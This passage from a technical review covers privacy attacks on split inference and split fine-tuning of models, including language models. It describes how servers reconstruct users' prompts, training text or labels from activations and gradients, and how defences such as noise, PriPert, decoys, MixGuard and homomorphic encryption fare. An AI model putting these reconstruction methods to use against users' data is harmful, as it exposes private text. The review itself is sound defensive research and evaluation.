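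| Blocks on the user's device | General questions, precision / recall | Medical questions, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% / 98.9% | 99.9% / 99.6% |
| 3 | 99.3% / 97.0% | 99.6% / 98.5% |
| 4 | 95.8% / 91.1% | 98.4% / 95.3% |
| 5 | 92.9% / 85.5% | 96.9% / 91.2% |
| 6 | 86.1% / 77.1% | 93.8% / 85.2% |
| 7 | 77.7% / 69.8% | 86.8% / 75.8% |

The decline comes from the combination of depth and deletion. With five blocks, precision on general questions was 92.9% with deletion and 99.8% without it. These figures are also from the smallest model. On Qwen3-30B, the same deletion at the same depth left precision at 97.4%.

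ActInv also resembles Qu and colleagues' attack without its two improvements, a version that recovered only 38.5% of tokens after 60 layers of Llama-65B. A simple search is enough when the model is split after a few layers. A deeper split requires a more sophisticated search, but the better attacks largely make up for the added difficulty.

Splitting the model at a later layer helps more against an attacker who has to learn from examples. Luo and colleagues also found early layers easier to attack than later ones. Activations take on more of their context as they pass through the model, so the attacker probably needs more examples to recognise the same token in different contexts. Cunningham's attacker had only about 880 examples and a test set of 221, and its results varied by up to 10 percentage points between runs. The fall from 59% to 35% therefore shows the effect of depth on a weak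 attack, and Cunningham presents the figures as a minimum.

Fan and Wang's comparison of attacks needs to be read with the same care. On Qwen3-8B with a cut after five blocks, ActInv scored 99.5%, Qu and colleagues' attack 98.5% and Dong and colleagues' 88.3%. But Fan and Wang used the attack Dong and colleagues designed for deep layers, not the one for shallow layers. ActInv took 7.2 minutes per prompt on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Elsewhere the paper gives 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt, but the time it reports per token implies about 400 seconds. Either is fast enough for an attacker working on recordings.

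### Adding noise or rounding

The defence that takes the least computation is to add random noise to the activations before sending them. Qu and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, with its strength set by σ. The attack still recovered 87.7% of tokens at σ = 0.1 and 79.5% at σ = 1. At σ = 1, the noise was already damaging the model's answers, and their perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose to 14.2.

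With noise of strength σ = 1, Fan and Wang found that ActInv's precision on general questions fell to 3.6% on Qwen3-0.6B, but only to 78.7% on Falcon3-1B. The size of typical activations differs between models, and probably between layers too, so the same σ can be large relative to one model's activations and small relative to another's. Both models' answers were useless at this noise level, scoring about 0.5 out of 4 with GPT-4o as the judge. With a tenth of the noise, Qwen's answers scored 2.6, but ActInv's precision rose back to 94.5%.

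Rounding the activations has a similar problem. Qu and colleagues' attack remained accurate when the activations were rounded to 8-bit numbers. Rounding them to 4 bits made the attack considerably less accurate, but it also raised the language model's perplexity to 28.3.

Differential privacy is a more principled way to choose the noise. The user picks a privacy level, which sets how hard it must be to tell apart the data from different inputs, and a formula gives the amount of noise needed. Dong and colleagues tested this kind of noise, along with rounding, random deletion and noise on the input embeddings. Their attacks could still recover text with a similar meaning even when the noise had seriously degraded the model's answers. The formal guarantee still holds in such a case, but it is too weak to protect the prompt.

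Qu and colleagues, and Fan and Wang, describe running their usual attacks against the noise without adapting them to it. Their results still count against the defence, because an attacker who planned for the noise could only do better.

### PriPert: changing the activations that matter most

Much of the random noise added to activations does little to mislead an attacker. Suppose a model's layers turn two numbers, $x$ and $y$, into the activations $10x$ and $0.1y$. If the user adds 0.1 to the first activation, the attacker's estimate of $x$ is off by only 0.01, but adding 0.1 to the second makes the estimate of $y$ off by 1. A user who wants to mislead the attacker with as little change as possible should therefore alter the second activation.

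PriPert, Fan and Wang's defence, applies this to the layers on the user's device. It looks for the change $\delta$ that causes the largest error $\Delta$ in the recovered embeddings while staying within a budget $\mu$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert \Delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \mu$$

The software estimates the effect of each change from gradients. In the version that worked best, the budget limits how many activations may change, and the software sets the chosen ones to zero. Fan and Wang compared this with ordinary sparsification, which simply zeroes the smallest activations. These are the results for Qwen3-30B on general questions, with GPT-4o's scores for accuracy and completeness averaged on a scale from 0 to 4:

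| Activations set to zero | Sparsification: attack precision | Sparsification: answer score | PriPert: attack precision | PriPert: answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 3.51 | 92.7% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.1% | 2.73 | 74.0% | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 1.95 | 47.8% | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.9% | 1.78 | 26.3% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.8% | 1.47 | 19.5% | 2.17 |

PriPert gives better privacy and better answers in every row. With half of the activations set to zero, it also cut the score of Qu and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B from 95.6% to 46.1%. But an answer score of 2.73 is a considerable loss of quality, and nearly half of the recovered tokens are still right. Medical questions are harder to protect, probably because their unusual words have isolated embeddings.

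The calculation takes 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, compared with 1 second for sparsification. Protecting only the most revealing words would reduce this to about 1.2 seconds. A phone would take longer, since it has a much slower chip and PriPert has to compute gradients as well as run the layers.

Fan and Wang considered an attacker who knows about PriPert and so ignores the zeros, comparing only the activations that remain. They argue that ActInv already does this because it compares activations by cosine similarity, which they describe as insensitive to zeros. This doesn't seem right, because the zeros can make a wrong guess score higher than the correct one. Suppose the real activations are (3, 4) and PriPert sends (3, 0). The correct guess, (3, 4), has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with what the server received, while a wrong guess of (3, 0) scores 1. If the attacker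 left out the second number, the correct guess would match exactly.

PriPert leaves some activations unchanged, which could be a serious weakness. A token in Mistral 7B has 4,096 activations, so zeroing half of them would leave 2,048 exact values. That should be enough to tell one token from another in a left-to-right search like the one Qu and colleagues used. Fan and Wang do not report testing such an attack. They prove a minimum error for the recovered embeddings, but their proof that this error hides the token applies to an attacker who picks the nearest embedding, whereas a left-to-right search picks tokens by their activations.

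Their explanation of why the attacks succeed is also less settled than the attacks. They measured how much each type of layer magnifies small errors when an attacker works backwards, and concluded that the non-linear steps magnify them very little. If so, skipping a layer that strongly magnifies errors should make the attack more successful, but the correlations they report, between −0.59 and −0.81, suggest the opposite.

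### Keeping more layers on the device

Cunningham's defence is to run more of the model locally. The last layers also run on the user's machine, where they turn the server's results into words, so the server has access to activations near both ends of the model. Eight local layers at the input end protect only the prompt, and protecting the answer equally well would take another eight at the output end. Those sixteen layers are half of Mistral 7B's 32. With 4-bit weights, a phone would have to store about 1.75 GB of a 3.5 GB model, which would remove much of the reason for splitting it.

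Adding local layers affects speed less, at least on the desktop graphics card that Cunningham used. Each extra layer adds about 3 milliseconds to a step that already takes 120 milliseconds, most of which is spent waiting for the network. Cunningham estimates that ten local layers, five at each end, would make the system 10% to 15% slower.

Speculative decoding can win some of this back by producing more than one token per round trip. Cunningham's version, lookahead decoding, works as follows:

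1. While the model writes, the software collects short sequences of tokens that come up in its earlier guesses.
2. When one of these sequences might fit, the user's machine sends activations for several guessed tokens at once.
3. The server runs them all through its layers in a single pass and returns the results.
4. The user's machine finishes the calculation and keeps the guesses that match what the model would have written anyway. It discards the rest.

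Guessing does not change the text, provided that the model always chooses its most likely next token. With a network delay of about 78 milliseconds, each round trip produced an average of 1.2 tokens, and speed rose modestly, from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second. Computer code, which is repetitive, reached 10.5 tokens per second in a test with longer guesses, while creative writing became very slightly slower because so many guesses were wrong. A shorter delay would help much more. Cunningham projects 15 to 19 tokens per second at 20 milliseconds.

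Cunningham trained a new attack for each position of the cut, so this defence, unlike PriPert's, was tested against an attacker prepared for it. However, the attacker did not have the weights of the local layers. Mistral 7B is public, so a real server could download them and use ActInv or Qu and colleagues' attack. Cunningham acknowledges this and recommends fine-tuning the local layers privately, for instance with LoRA adapters. Qu and colleagues' attack still reached 85.4% on Guanaco with the adapters for 60 layers missing, which suggests private fine-tuning would do little to stop a determined attacker.

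## What leaks when a split model is trained

Private fine-tuning can itself leak text. A phone that can't hold a whole model can't train one either, so it may need a server's help. In split learning, the phone sends activations forward across the cut, as it does when running a finished model, but gradients also travel back.

### One training step on a phone

Palanisamy, Moti and colleagues (2020), in *SplitEasy*, built a toolkit for doing this on an iPhone XR with 3 GB of memory. The phone keeps the first and last layers, and a server with an Nvidia graphics card runs the middle ones. Each training step takes four messages:

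1. The phone runs a picture through the first layers and sends the activations to the server.
2. The server runs the middle layers, and the phone fetches the result.
3. The phone runs the last layers and compares the answer with the correct label, which never leaves the phone. It updates the last layers and sends the server the gradient for the numbers it received in message 2.
4. The server updates the middle layers and calculates the gradient for the activations in message 1. The phone fetches this gradient and updates the first layers.

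Training software normally finds gradients by tracing every operation back from the error, which it can't do across two machines. SplitEasy gets round this by giving the server a made-up target. Suppose the server's output was 5 and the phone sends back a gradient of 2. The server sets a target of 3 and trains its layers to reduce half the squared difference. The gradient of that error is 5 − 3 = 2, exactly what the phone sent. (The published formula adds the gradient where it should subtract it, which would make the model worse. The method's accuracy was close to that of ordinary training, so the code presumably has the right sign.)

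Palanisamy and colleagues wrote that outsiders would know neither the data nor what the model was learning. Elsewhere in the paper they were more careful, calling split learning "privacy-aware" rather than "privacy-preserving" because other researchers had already extracted private data from gradients.

Keeping the labels on the phone does little to protect text. A language model learns by predicting each next token, so its labels are the text itself, shifted by one place. A server that calculated the error would need those labels, so it would have the text. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* that even in the three-part layout, a server with a copy of the last layers can apply them to its own output and read the predicted tokens. They argue that noise can't solve this because training is meant to improve those same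 predictions, so noise strong enough to hide them from the server would also disrupt the training.

### A server that chooses what to send back

The phone updates its layers with whatever gradient the server sends in message 4. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) used this to take control of the phone's layers, an attack they called feature-space hijacking. The server needs some public pictures of the same general kind as the private ones, but it doesn't need to know the design of the phone's layers or what the model is for.

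The server trains a small pilot network that turns public pictures into activations, and a second network that turns those activations back into pictures. It also trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the pilot's activations from the phone's. Instead of gradients for the real task, the server sends the phone gradients that make its activations harder to distinguish from the pilot's. Eventually the phone's activations resemble the pilot's closely enough that the server can use the second network to turn them back into the private pictures.

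The attack took about 1,000 training steps for handwritten digits and 3,000 for celebrities' faces. Splitting the model at a deeper layer slowed the attack but hardly affected the final pictures, and the attack on faces also worked with public photos from a different collection. Pasquini and colleagues considered a defence that trains the phone's layers to produce activations less closely related to the original picture. The server could overcome it by making its training signal 25 times stronger.

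Keeping the labels on the phone doesn't stop the attack either. The server can ignore message 3 when it forges message 4. It can also train a dummy network to produce convincing outputs for message 2, so that the error measured on the phone falls and the attack raises no suspicion.

### What gradients add for a passive observer

Later attacks on language models need no tampering. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) introduced BiSR, which first trains a network to guess the text from the activations, then adjusts the guess until it also fits the gradients. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), starting from a reasonable guess keeps the gradient search from getting stuck on a poor answer. But an attacker can recover most of a prompt from activations alone when a model is only being run, so it isn't obvious how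 much the gradients contribute.

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, measured this in October. They fine-tuned ten copies of the public GPT-2 small, varying only the random choices made during training, and froze their weights. They split each copy after the sixth of its twelve layers and recorded the activations and gradients for 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. They ran the attack twice on each copy, which gave 5,120 reconstructions. The attacker had the public version of the first six layers and 32 public passages to practise on, but not the server's layers or the labels. Two computers simulated the exchange, with no phone involved.

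One attacker saw only the activations. It used a simple formula learned from the public passages to list the 32 most likely tokens for each position. It then chose among them from left to right, as in Qu and colleagues' attack on prompts, but kept the two best partial texts at each step instead of one.

The other attacker also saw the gradients. It took 16 candidates from the activations and 16 from the gradient at the previous position. If the next word is "London", moving the previous activation in a direction that makes "London" more likely would reduce the error. The gradient points the opposite way, so the attacker reverses it and looks for tokens whose embeddings point in a similar direction. Both attackers tried the same number of candidates and kept the same number of partial texts, so a longer search can't explain any advantage from the gradients.

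| | Activations only | Activations and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered | 94.20% | 97.38% |
| Whole passages expected if errors were independent | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Whole passages recovered | 13.71% | 37.77% |

A gain of three percentage points in tokens nearly tripled the number of complete passages, because a passage counts only if all 32 tokens are right. If errors were independent, the chance of that would be the token rate raised to the 32nd power:

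$$0.9420^{32} \approx 0.148, \qquad 0.9738^{32} \approx 0.428$$

The measured figures are slightly lower because the errors cluster at the start. A companion paper on the same experiment, *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), reports that the first token was wrong in 47% of reconstructions without gradients and 46% with them, since no earlier position has a gradient that points to it. This alone limits both attackers to recovering about 54% of whole passages. Over the other 31 tokens, the gradients reduced the error rate from 4.5% to 1.2%. Calculating the first token separately predicts that 12.8% of whole passages would be recovered without gradients and 36.9% with them, much closer to the measured figures. About a third of the first-token errors were only a missing or extra space, which a person reading the stolen text wouldn't notice.

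Politis and Pappas also gave the attacker gradients from the wrong passage, and in another test replaced the tokens suggested by the gradient with random ones. Recovery fell to about 93.9% in both cases, slightly lower than with no gradients, so the gain came from information in the gradients. That information was also hard to remove, as the attacker still recovered 96.83% of tokens when the gradient was mixed with equally strong random noise.

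A deeper cut reduced leakage from the activations but increased leakage from the gradients. When the cut moved from layer three to layer six, recovery from the activations fell from 97.39% to 94.20%, but recovery from the gradients alone rose from about 24% of tokens to 50%. The gradients probably revealed more because they had passed back through fewer layers.

GPT-2 is small and old, the passages were short, and the attackers saw each one only once. A real server would receive gradients throughout training, often several times for the same text, which could make an attack more effective.

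### How returned gradients exposed the decoys

A defence can hide the activations well and still fail because of the gradients. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, September 2026) examined a system that split the training of Qwen3-0.6B between a trusted machine and a cloud server. Each batch contained 32 real rows of activations and 48 decoy rows. The trusted machine also compressed the rows, rotated them with a secret key and added noise.

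As in SplitEasy's message 3, the trusted machine calculated the error and sent the gradient to the server. It calculated the error from only the real rows, because the decoys weren't part of the training task. Changing a decoy could not change the error, so the decoy's gradient was exactly zero. The server could find the real rows by discarding every row of zeros. This worked on all 4,096 batches in each of nine training runs.

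The system had passed a privacy check that tested only the activations. Politis and Pappas repeated the check on six runs of a configuration that lost little model quality. All six passed when the attacker saw only activations but failed when the attacker also saw gradients.

The zeros revealed which rows were real but not their contents. An attack that tried to recover the contents did only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points better than always guessing the most common token. Still, the zeros made the decoys useless, so the system had to rely on its other protections.

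The repair limited the size of each row's gradient and added noise to every row, which reduced model quality only slightly. The test then classified only 40% of the rows correctly, the same score as calling every row real, since 32 of the 80 rows are real. This shows that the exact zeros are gone, but an attacker might still be able to tell some rows apart by comparing their sizes or averaging them over many training steps.

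### Mixing real activations with decoys

Secret mixup, which the GPT-2 experiment also tested, blends real and decoy data. Each activation the phone sends is three parts real and one part decoy, with the decoy taken from earlier training text. The phone then corrects the returned gradient for the decoy's influence, which also avoids leaving rows of zeros.

Politis and Pappas attacked it in 24 settings, which varied the attack, the cut and the attacker's copy of the phone's layers:

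| What the attacker recovered | No defence | Secret mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 67–97% | 48–66% |
| Numbers | 98–100% | 94–97% |
| All tokens | – | 83–91% |
| Whole passages | – | At most 1.5% |

The defence kept whole-passage recovery low, but that is easy to achieve. An attacker who gets 90% of tokens right would recover only about 3% of 32-token passages if the errors were independent. Somebody whose medical notes were in the training data would care much more about whether the names and numbers could be recovered. The defence also made the model considerably worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity by 27% to 32%. The attacks didn't take the mixing into account, so an attacker who did could recover more.

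*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version called MixGuard, in which the decoys cancel out. If the real activation is 5 and the decoy is 3, the phone sends two mixtures, 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 and 5 + 3 = 8. If the server's layers just multiplied by 10, the server would return 130 and 80, and the phone would subtract the second from the first to get 50, the correct result for 5.

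The server could try subtracting too, so the phone scrambles the mixtures with another secret before sending them. Real layers are more complex and the decoys don't cancel exactly, so the phone also uses a small correction network that it has trained on public text. MixGuard also inserts secret random tokens into the text and adds noise to the gradients. The server has to process at least two mixtures for every real input, which at least doubles its work.

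Chen and colleagues tested MixGuard on Qwen3-1.7B with school mathematics problems. The trained model solved 45.5% of the problems, compared with 46.9% without protection. They scored the stolen text with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the wording appears in the same order:

| Attack | What it uses | No defence | Simple mixing | MixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | Activations | 0.760 | 0.461 | 0.042 |
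| TAG | Gradients | 0.743 | 0.481 | 0.303 |
| BiSR | Both | 0.424 | 0.299 | 0.106 |

The improvement over simple mixing is large, especially for the activations, but the gradients still leak noticeably more. ROUGE-L gives a patient's name no more weight than the word "the", so we can't tell from these scores whether MixGuard protects names better than secret mixup.

The BiSR row is odd because BiSR starts with SIP's guess and tries to improve it, yet it scored much worse than SIP on the undefended model. In the GPT-2 experiment, the same kind of refinement raised recovery from 91.67% to 93.21%. Chen and colleagues' version of BiSR may not have been working well. If so, its low score against MixGuard is weak evidence of protection.

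Jin and colleagues propose PrivPair, in which the phone trains two small networks together. One disguises the activations before they leave the phone, and the other turns the server's output back into something the last layers can use. The server doesn't have the second network, so applying its own copy of the last layers should no longer reveal the text. Unlike random noise, the disguise doesn't have to leave the activations readable to both the server and the phone.

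### What a fair test needs

An attack's failure against a defence is meaningful only if the attack works on the undefended model. *LLM-Attack Suite* therefore passes a defence only if the best attack stays within a set limit over at least three training runs, and an attack of the same kind has exceeded that limit on an undefended model. The limit is one percentage point above the recovery rate from always guessing the most common token. The rule uses a cautious upper estimate of recovery, so a defence can also fail because the test was too small.

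A defence can pass a leakage test and still make the model much worse. One defence multiplied the activations by a fixed random table and passed because the attack did worse than guessing, but the model learned very little. Testers therefore need to measure the model's quality as well as the leak.

The attacker in the random table test also didn't know the table existed. Knowing about a defence can make an attack much more effective, as it did with disguised weights. In another test, Politis and Pappas compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, and gave the attacker the compression method. The attacker still recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens on average, depending on where the model was cut.

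The choice of text matters as well. A simple attack on undefended GPT-2 gave these results:

| Text | Guessing the commonest token | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial clinical notes | 6% | 100% |
| Computer code | 20% | 65% |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 63% |

The attack scored similarly on code and Wikipedia, but its gain over the baseline was smaller for code because much of the code consists of a few very common tokens. The perfect score for clinical notes is less alarming because the researchers generated the notes from templates, and real notes would be less predictable.

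In November 2026, Politis and Pappas, in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, went back over their own experiments and sorted the privacy claims into five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A tested, working attack exceeds the limit | Gradients reveal the decoys |
| Non-detection | A working attack stays within the limit | An eavesdropper without the key can't read rotated activations |
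| Undetermined | Nobody has shown that the attack works | A failed attack that also fails its control test |
| Invalid | The test measures something else | Labels shifted by one token |
| Out of scope | The claim covers a stronger attacker than the test did | A check on activations alone, used as proof against a server that also sees gradients |

Because the labels were shifted, the test measured how well the activations predicted the next token, so it provided no evidence about whether someone could recover the current one. In the phrase "the cat sat", the test compared the token the attacker inferred from the activation for "cat" with the label "sat". An attacker who correctly answered "cat" would have scored nothing, and the defence would have looked safe.

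Leaks found by sound tests still count when other tests are faulty. In one set of experiments, Politis and Pappas planned 24 privacy tests for 19 versions of a defended system, but only four tests passed their checks beforehand. Those four still found leaks in 13 versions. The other six versions failed either because the model had become too inaccurate or because the server's layers contributed too little to its training. Repairing the remaining 20 tests could only have uncovered more leaks.

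The November review covers one team's work, and the team chose the cases after seeing the results, so it can't show how common these mistakes are elsewhere. The September audit examined three outside studies of split language models, including the one that introduced BiSR. None of the three had planted a known leak to check that its tests could detect one.

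## Computing on encrypted data at the split

With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted activations and returns an encrypted result. Only the phone has the secret key to decrypt it. By contrast, noise, decoys and mixing all leave the server with numbers it can read, and the attacks on split training used those numbers.

### A score computed from three hidden features

Suppose a phone has reduced a photo to three features, 2, 5 and 1, and a server holds the weights 3, 1 and 4. The score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 15. The goal is for the phone to get this score without revealing the features to the server.

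In a toy version of the encryption, all numbers wrap round at 10,000 and the phone's secret key is 7. To encrypt a feature, the phone multiplies it by 100 and adds a small random error. It then picks a large random number, multiplies that by the key and adds the result. For the first feature, this gives 201 + 7 × 1,234 = 8,839. The phone sends the server only the last two columns of this table:

| Feature | Times 100, with error | Random number | Total |
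|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | 1,234 | 8,839 |
| 5 | 499 | 4,321 | 746 |
| 1 | 101 | 3,105 | 1,836 |

The server applies its weights to both columns. The random numbers give 3 × 1,234 + 4,321 + 4 × 3,105 = 20,443, which wraps to 443. The totals give 34,607, which wraps to 4,607. The server returns both results, and the phone computes 4,607 − 7 × 443 = 1,506. Dividing by 100 gives 15.06, which is the right score plus a small amount left over from the random errors.

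Anyone could guess a key of 7, but a real key is a list of thousands of numbers. Reading the features without it would require solving a version of Learning with Errors. These numbers have the randomness that the problem requires, unlike ArrowCloak's disguised weights.

The encryption protects the user but not the model. A phone that encrypts the features 1, 0 and 0 gets back a score of about 3, which is the server's first weight. The encryption also doesn't prove that the server did the calculation correctly, so the designs below assume an honest-but-curious server.

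### What is cheap and what is expensive

Most of the systems below use CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, who published it in 2017. CKKS works with decimals and tolerates small errors like the 0.06 above. It also packs many numbers into one ciphertext, each in its own slot, and a single addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026) uses ciphertexts of about 263 KB with 4,096 slots. At that setting, a phone would have to send 135 MB if it encrypted 512 features separately, but all 512 fit in one ciphertext when packed together.

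Additions take little computation because the server only adds matching numbers, and the errors grow slowly. Multiplications produce much larger numbers. In the toy version, multiplying the first two scaled features gives 201 × 499 = 100,299, far above the limit of 10,000. CKKS therefore starts with a much higher limit and scales the result down after each multiplication, which also lowers the limit. Eventually the limit is too low for another multiplication, as Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) explain in *Split Without a Leak*. A deeper network needs a higher starting limit, which means larger ciphertexts and slower arithmetic. Bootstrapping, which Gentry introduced in 2009, can restore a ciphertext so that it allows more multiplications, but it takes a lot of computation itself.

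Packing creates another expense. If the server has the products 6, 5 and 4 in separate slots, it can't add them directly, because an addition only combines numbers in the same slot. It has to rotate the slots first:

$$(6, 5, 4, 0) + (4, 0, 6, 5) = (10, 5, 10, 5)$$

$$(10, 5, 10, 5) + (5, 10, 5, 10) = (15, 15, 15, 15)$$

A rotated ciphertext no longer matches the phone's secret key, so the server has to convert it with a rotation key. This takes far more computation than an addition, and each rotation distance needs its own key.

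Non-linear steps are difficult because the server can only add and multiply. The common step that turns negative numbers into zero requires knowing whether a number is negative, which the encryption hides. Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, replace it with

$$\sigma(z) = (\alpha z)^2 + z$$

where the software learns $\alpha$ during training. They also replaced pooling by maximum with pooling by average, since finding a maximum requires comparisons too. After these changes, the accuracy of a VGG16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 was 88.5% instead of 93.4%, before any encryption.

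This overhead adds up in a deep network. Nguyen, Manh and colleagues describe several systems that encrypt the whole calculation. CryptoNets, from 2016, took about 250 seconds to recognise a handwritten digit with a shallow network, although its reported throughput implies that it handled about 4,096 digits at once. A later system took 2,271 seconds on one processor thread to run a 20-layer ResNet on one small picture. The newer NeuJeans took 56 seconds for ResNet-50.

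### Keeping the encrypted part small

Splitting the model can avoid most of this work, because only the server's layers have to run on encrypted data. In Split HE (2022), by Pereteanu, Alansary and Passerat-Palmbach, the server keeps the beginning and end of the network and gives the larger middle part to the user. The user encrypts the input, and the server runs the first part. The user decrypts the result, runs the middle layers without encryption, then encrypts their output and sends it to the server, which runs the last part. According to Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, this still takes several seconds per request and adds rounds of communication.

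Chen and Khisti (2024) object in *SECO* that Split HE exposes the middle of the model, the same weakness that attackers used to steal partly shielded networks. The user also knows the exact inputs and outputs of the server's first part, and could easily collect examples for training a copy.

### Split Ways: training on encrypted heartbeats

In *Split Ways*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) described their system as the first to use split learning on encrypted data. They trained a small network to sort heartbeats into five types, using 13,245 recorded beats for training and the same number for testing. The client ran two convolution layers, which turned each beat into 256 activations, and encrypted those with CKKS. The server held a single linear layer of about 1,300 weights. It returned five encrypted scores, which the client decrypted and compared with the correct label.

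Everything ran on one desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an Nvidia GTX 1070 Ti graphics card. The times and data below are for one pass through the training set, and each network trained for ten passes:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model on one machine | 88.06% | 4.8 s | 0 |
| Split, no encryption | 88.06% | 8.56 s | 33.06 Mb |
| Split, best encryption setting | 85.41% | 14,946 s | 4.49 Tb |
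| Split, smallest encryption setting | 22.65% | 5,018 s | 0.58 Tb |

The best setting took over four hours per pass, about 1,700 times as long as without encryption. The smallest setting was three times as fast, but its errors were so large that the network did little better than guessing among five types. Some of the drop in accuracy from 88.06% to 85.41% may have come from a simpler training method on the server's side rather than the encryption.

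The units in the last column are doubtful. The unencrypted activations alone take up about 13.6 megabytes per pass, but 33.06 megabits is only 4.1 megabytes, so "Mb" must mean megabytes. Even if "Tb" means terabits, the encrypted version sent about 560 gigabytes per pass to train a network of about 2,000 weights.

The overhead of encryption was higher on a larger collection of heart recordings. *Love or Hate?* (2023), from the same group, reports 65.42% accuracy with encryption and 67.68% without. Each encrypted pass took 72,534 seconds (about 20 hours) and transferred 115.64 Tb.

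### What the gradients gave away

After all this encryption, the client sent two gradients back to the server as ordinary readable numbers. One was the gradient for the server's outputs and the other was the gradient for its weights. For a linear layer these are closely related:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} \times a$$

where $J$ is the error, $y$ the server's output and $a$ the activation that the client had encrypted. If the output gradient is 2 and the weight gradient is 10, the activation must be 5. The server can find it by division, without touching the encryption.

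Khan and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that these gradients leaked the activations. They sent both so that the server would not have to calculate the weight gradient from the encrypted activations. If it did, the gradient and then the updated weights would also be encrypted, and each further training step would use up more of the multiplications that the encryption scheme allows.

*Split Without a Leak* demonstrates the attack on the group's own system. A batch of several heartbeats mixes their gradients, so the server has to solve a set of equations instead of dividing once. The researchers had the server request batches of five to match the five outputs. The recovered activations looked very similar to the real ones, and parts of them visibly resembled the original heartbeat. The server probably doesn't need to change the batch size, since the usual batches of four give it five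 equations for every four unknown activations.

*A More Secure Split* (2023), another paper from the group, did not fix this, because the server still received both gradients. Its more efficient packing of the activations cut the data from 4.49 to 0.67 Tb per pass at the best earlier setting, but lowered accuracy to 79.0%. It also added signatures and timestamps so that nobody between the client and the server could read or alter the messages unnoticed.

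The repair in *Split Without a Leak* works as follows:

1. The client sends only the gradient for the server's outputs.
2. The server combines it with the encrypted activations to get an encrypted weight gradient, and updates its weights, which become encrypted too.
3. The server adds a mask to the encrypted weights and sends them to the client.
4. The client decrypts the masked weights, which removes the accumulated errors, and returns them.
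5. The server subtracts the mask and continues with ordinary weights.

Nguyen, Khan and Michalas report that, on the same kind of PC, training was about 6 times as fast as in *Split Ways* and used almost 160 times less data.

The remaining gradient still reveals the label. With the usual way of measuring error, the gradient for each output is the probability the network gave that type, with 1 subtracted for the correct type. If the network gives the five types probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is correct, the server receives 0.1, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The only negative number marks the diagnosis, which the layout was supposed to keep on the client. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, also warns that gradients can reveal private labels with high accuracy despite homomorphic encryption.

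The survey describes CURE, a later system that encrypts the server's part of the model and, optionally, the input data. According to *TL++* (2026), CURE's encryption still takes too much computation for deep networks that need many training steps.

### PRICE: an encrypted final layer

Running a finished model is much easier than training one, because no gradients come back and the weights don't change. PRICE, from October 2026, uses homomorphic encryption only for the last layer of an image classifier:

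1. The phone sends a picture to an edge machine, a nearby computer that the user's organisation or mobile carrier runs.
2. The edge machine puts the picture through every layer except the last, which gives 512 or 768 features. It encrypts them with CKKS.
3. A cloud server multiplies the encrypted features by the last layer's weights and returns the encrypted scores.
4. The edge machine decrypts the scores and tells the phone which class won.

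The edge machine was an Nvidia Jetson Orin with 64 GB of memory. The cloud server had an Intel Core i9-13900K processor, and a 10-gigabit cable connected the two.

| Task | Edge (ms) | Network (ms) | Cloud (ms) | Total (ms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CIFAR-10 or landmarks (9 or 10 classes) | 20 | 19 | 18–19 | 57 | 95.9–99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 92 | 20 | 38 | 150 | 92.7% |
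| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 92 | 19 | 74 | 185 | 86.0% |

Accuracy was identical with and without encryption in every test. The total times cover the path from the edge machine to the cloud, so they exclude the time the phone takes to upload its picture.

Most of the gain in the cloud comes from avoiding rotations. The conventional Halevi–Shoup method treats a layer with 512 features and 10 classes as a square table with 512 rows, which takes 511 rotations. PRICE puts eight copies of the 512 features into the 4,096 slots, so the server can work on eight classes at once and cover all ten in two groups. This takes nine rotations, one to cover both groups and eight to add up the products. PRICE also needs fewer rotation keys, which shrinks the one-time setup data from 402 MB to 7 MB.

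At standard security settings, this made the cloud's calculation 12.2 to 31.8 times as fast as Halevi–Shoup. It was only 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast as a newer method from a system called PEGASUS, and for ten classes the two were nearly equal. Neither comparison includes time spent on the edge machine or the network.

PRICE protects the picture from the cloud but not from the edge machine. The phone sends the picture over an ordinary encrypted connection to the edge machine, which decrypts it, computes the features and holds the secret key. Users must therefore trust whoever runs the edge machine instead of the cloud. That could suit a hospital that already keeps its patients' scans, but it is less reassuring if a mobile carrier owns the machine. Nguyen, Manh and colleagues suggest that a TEE could protect an edge machine that users don't fully trust, but they leave this to future work.

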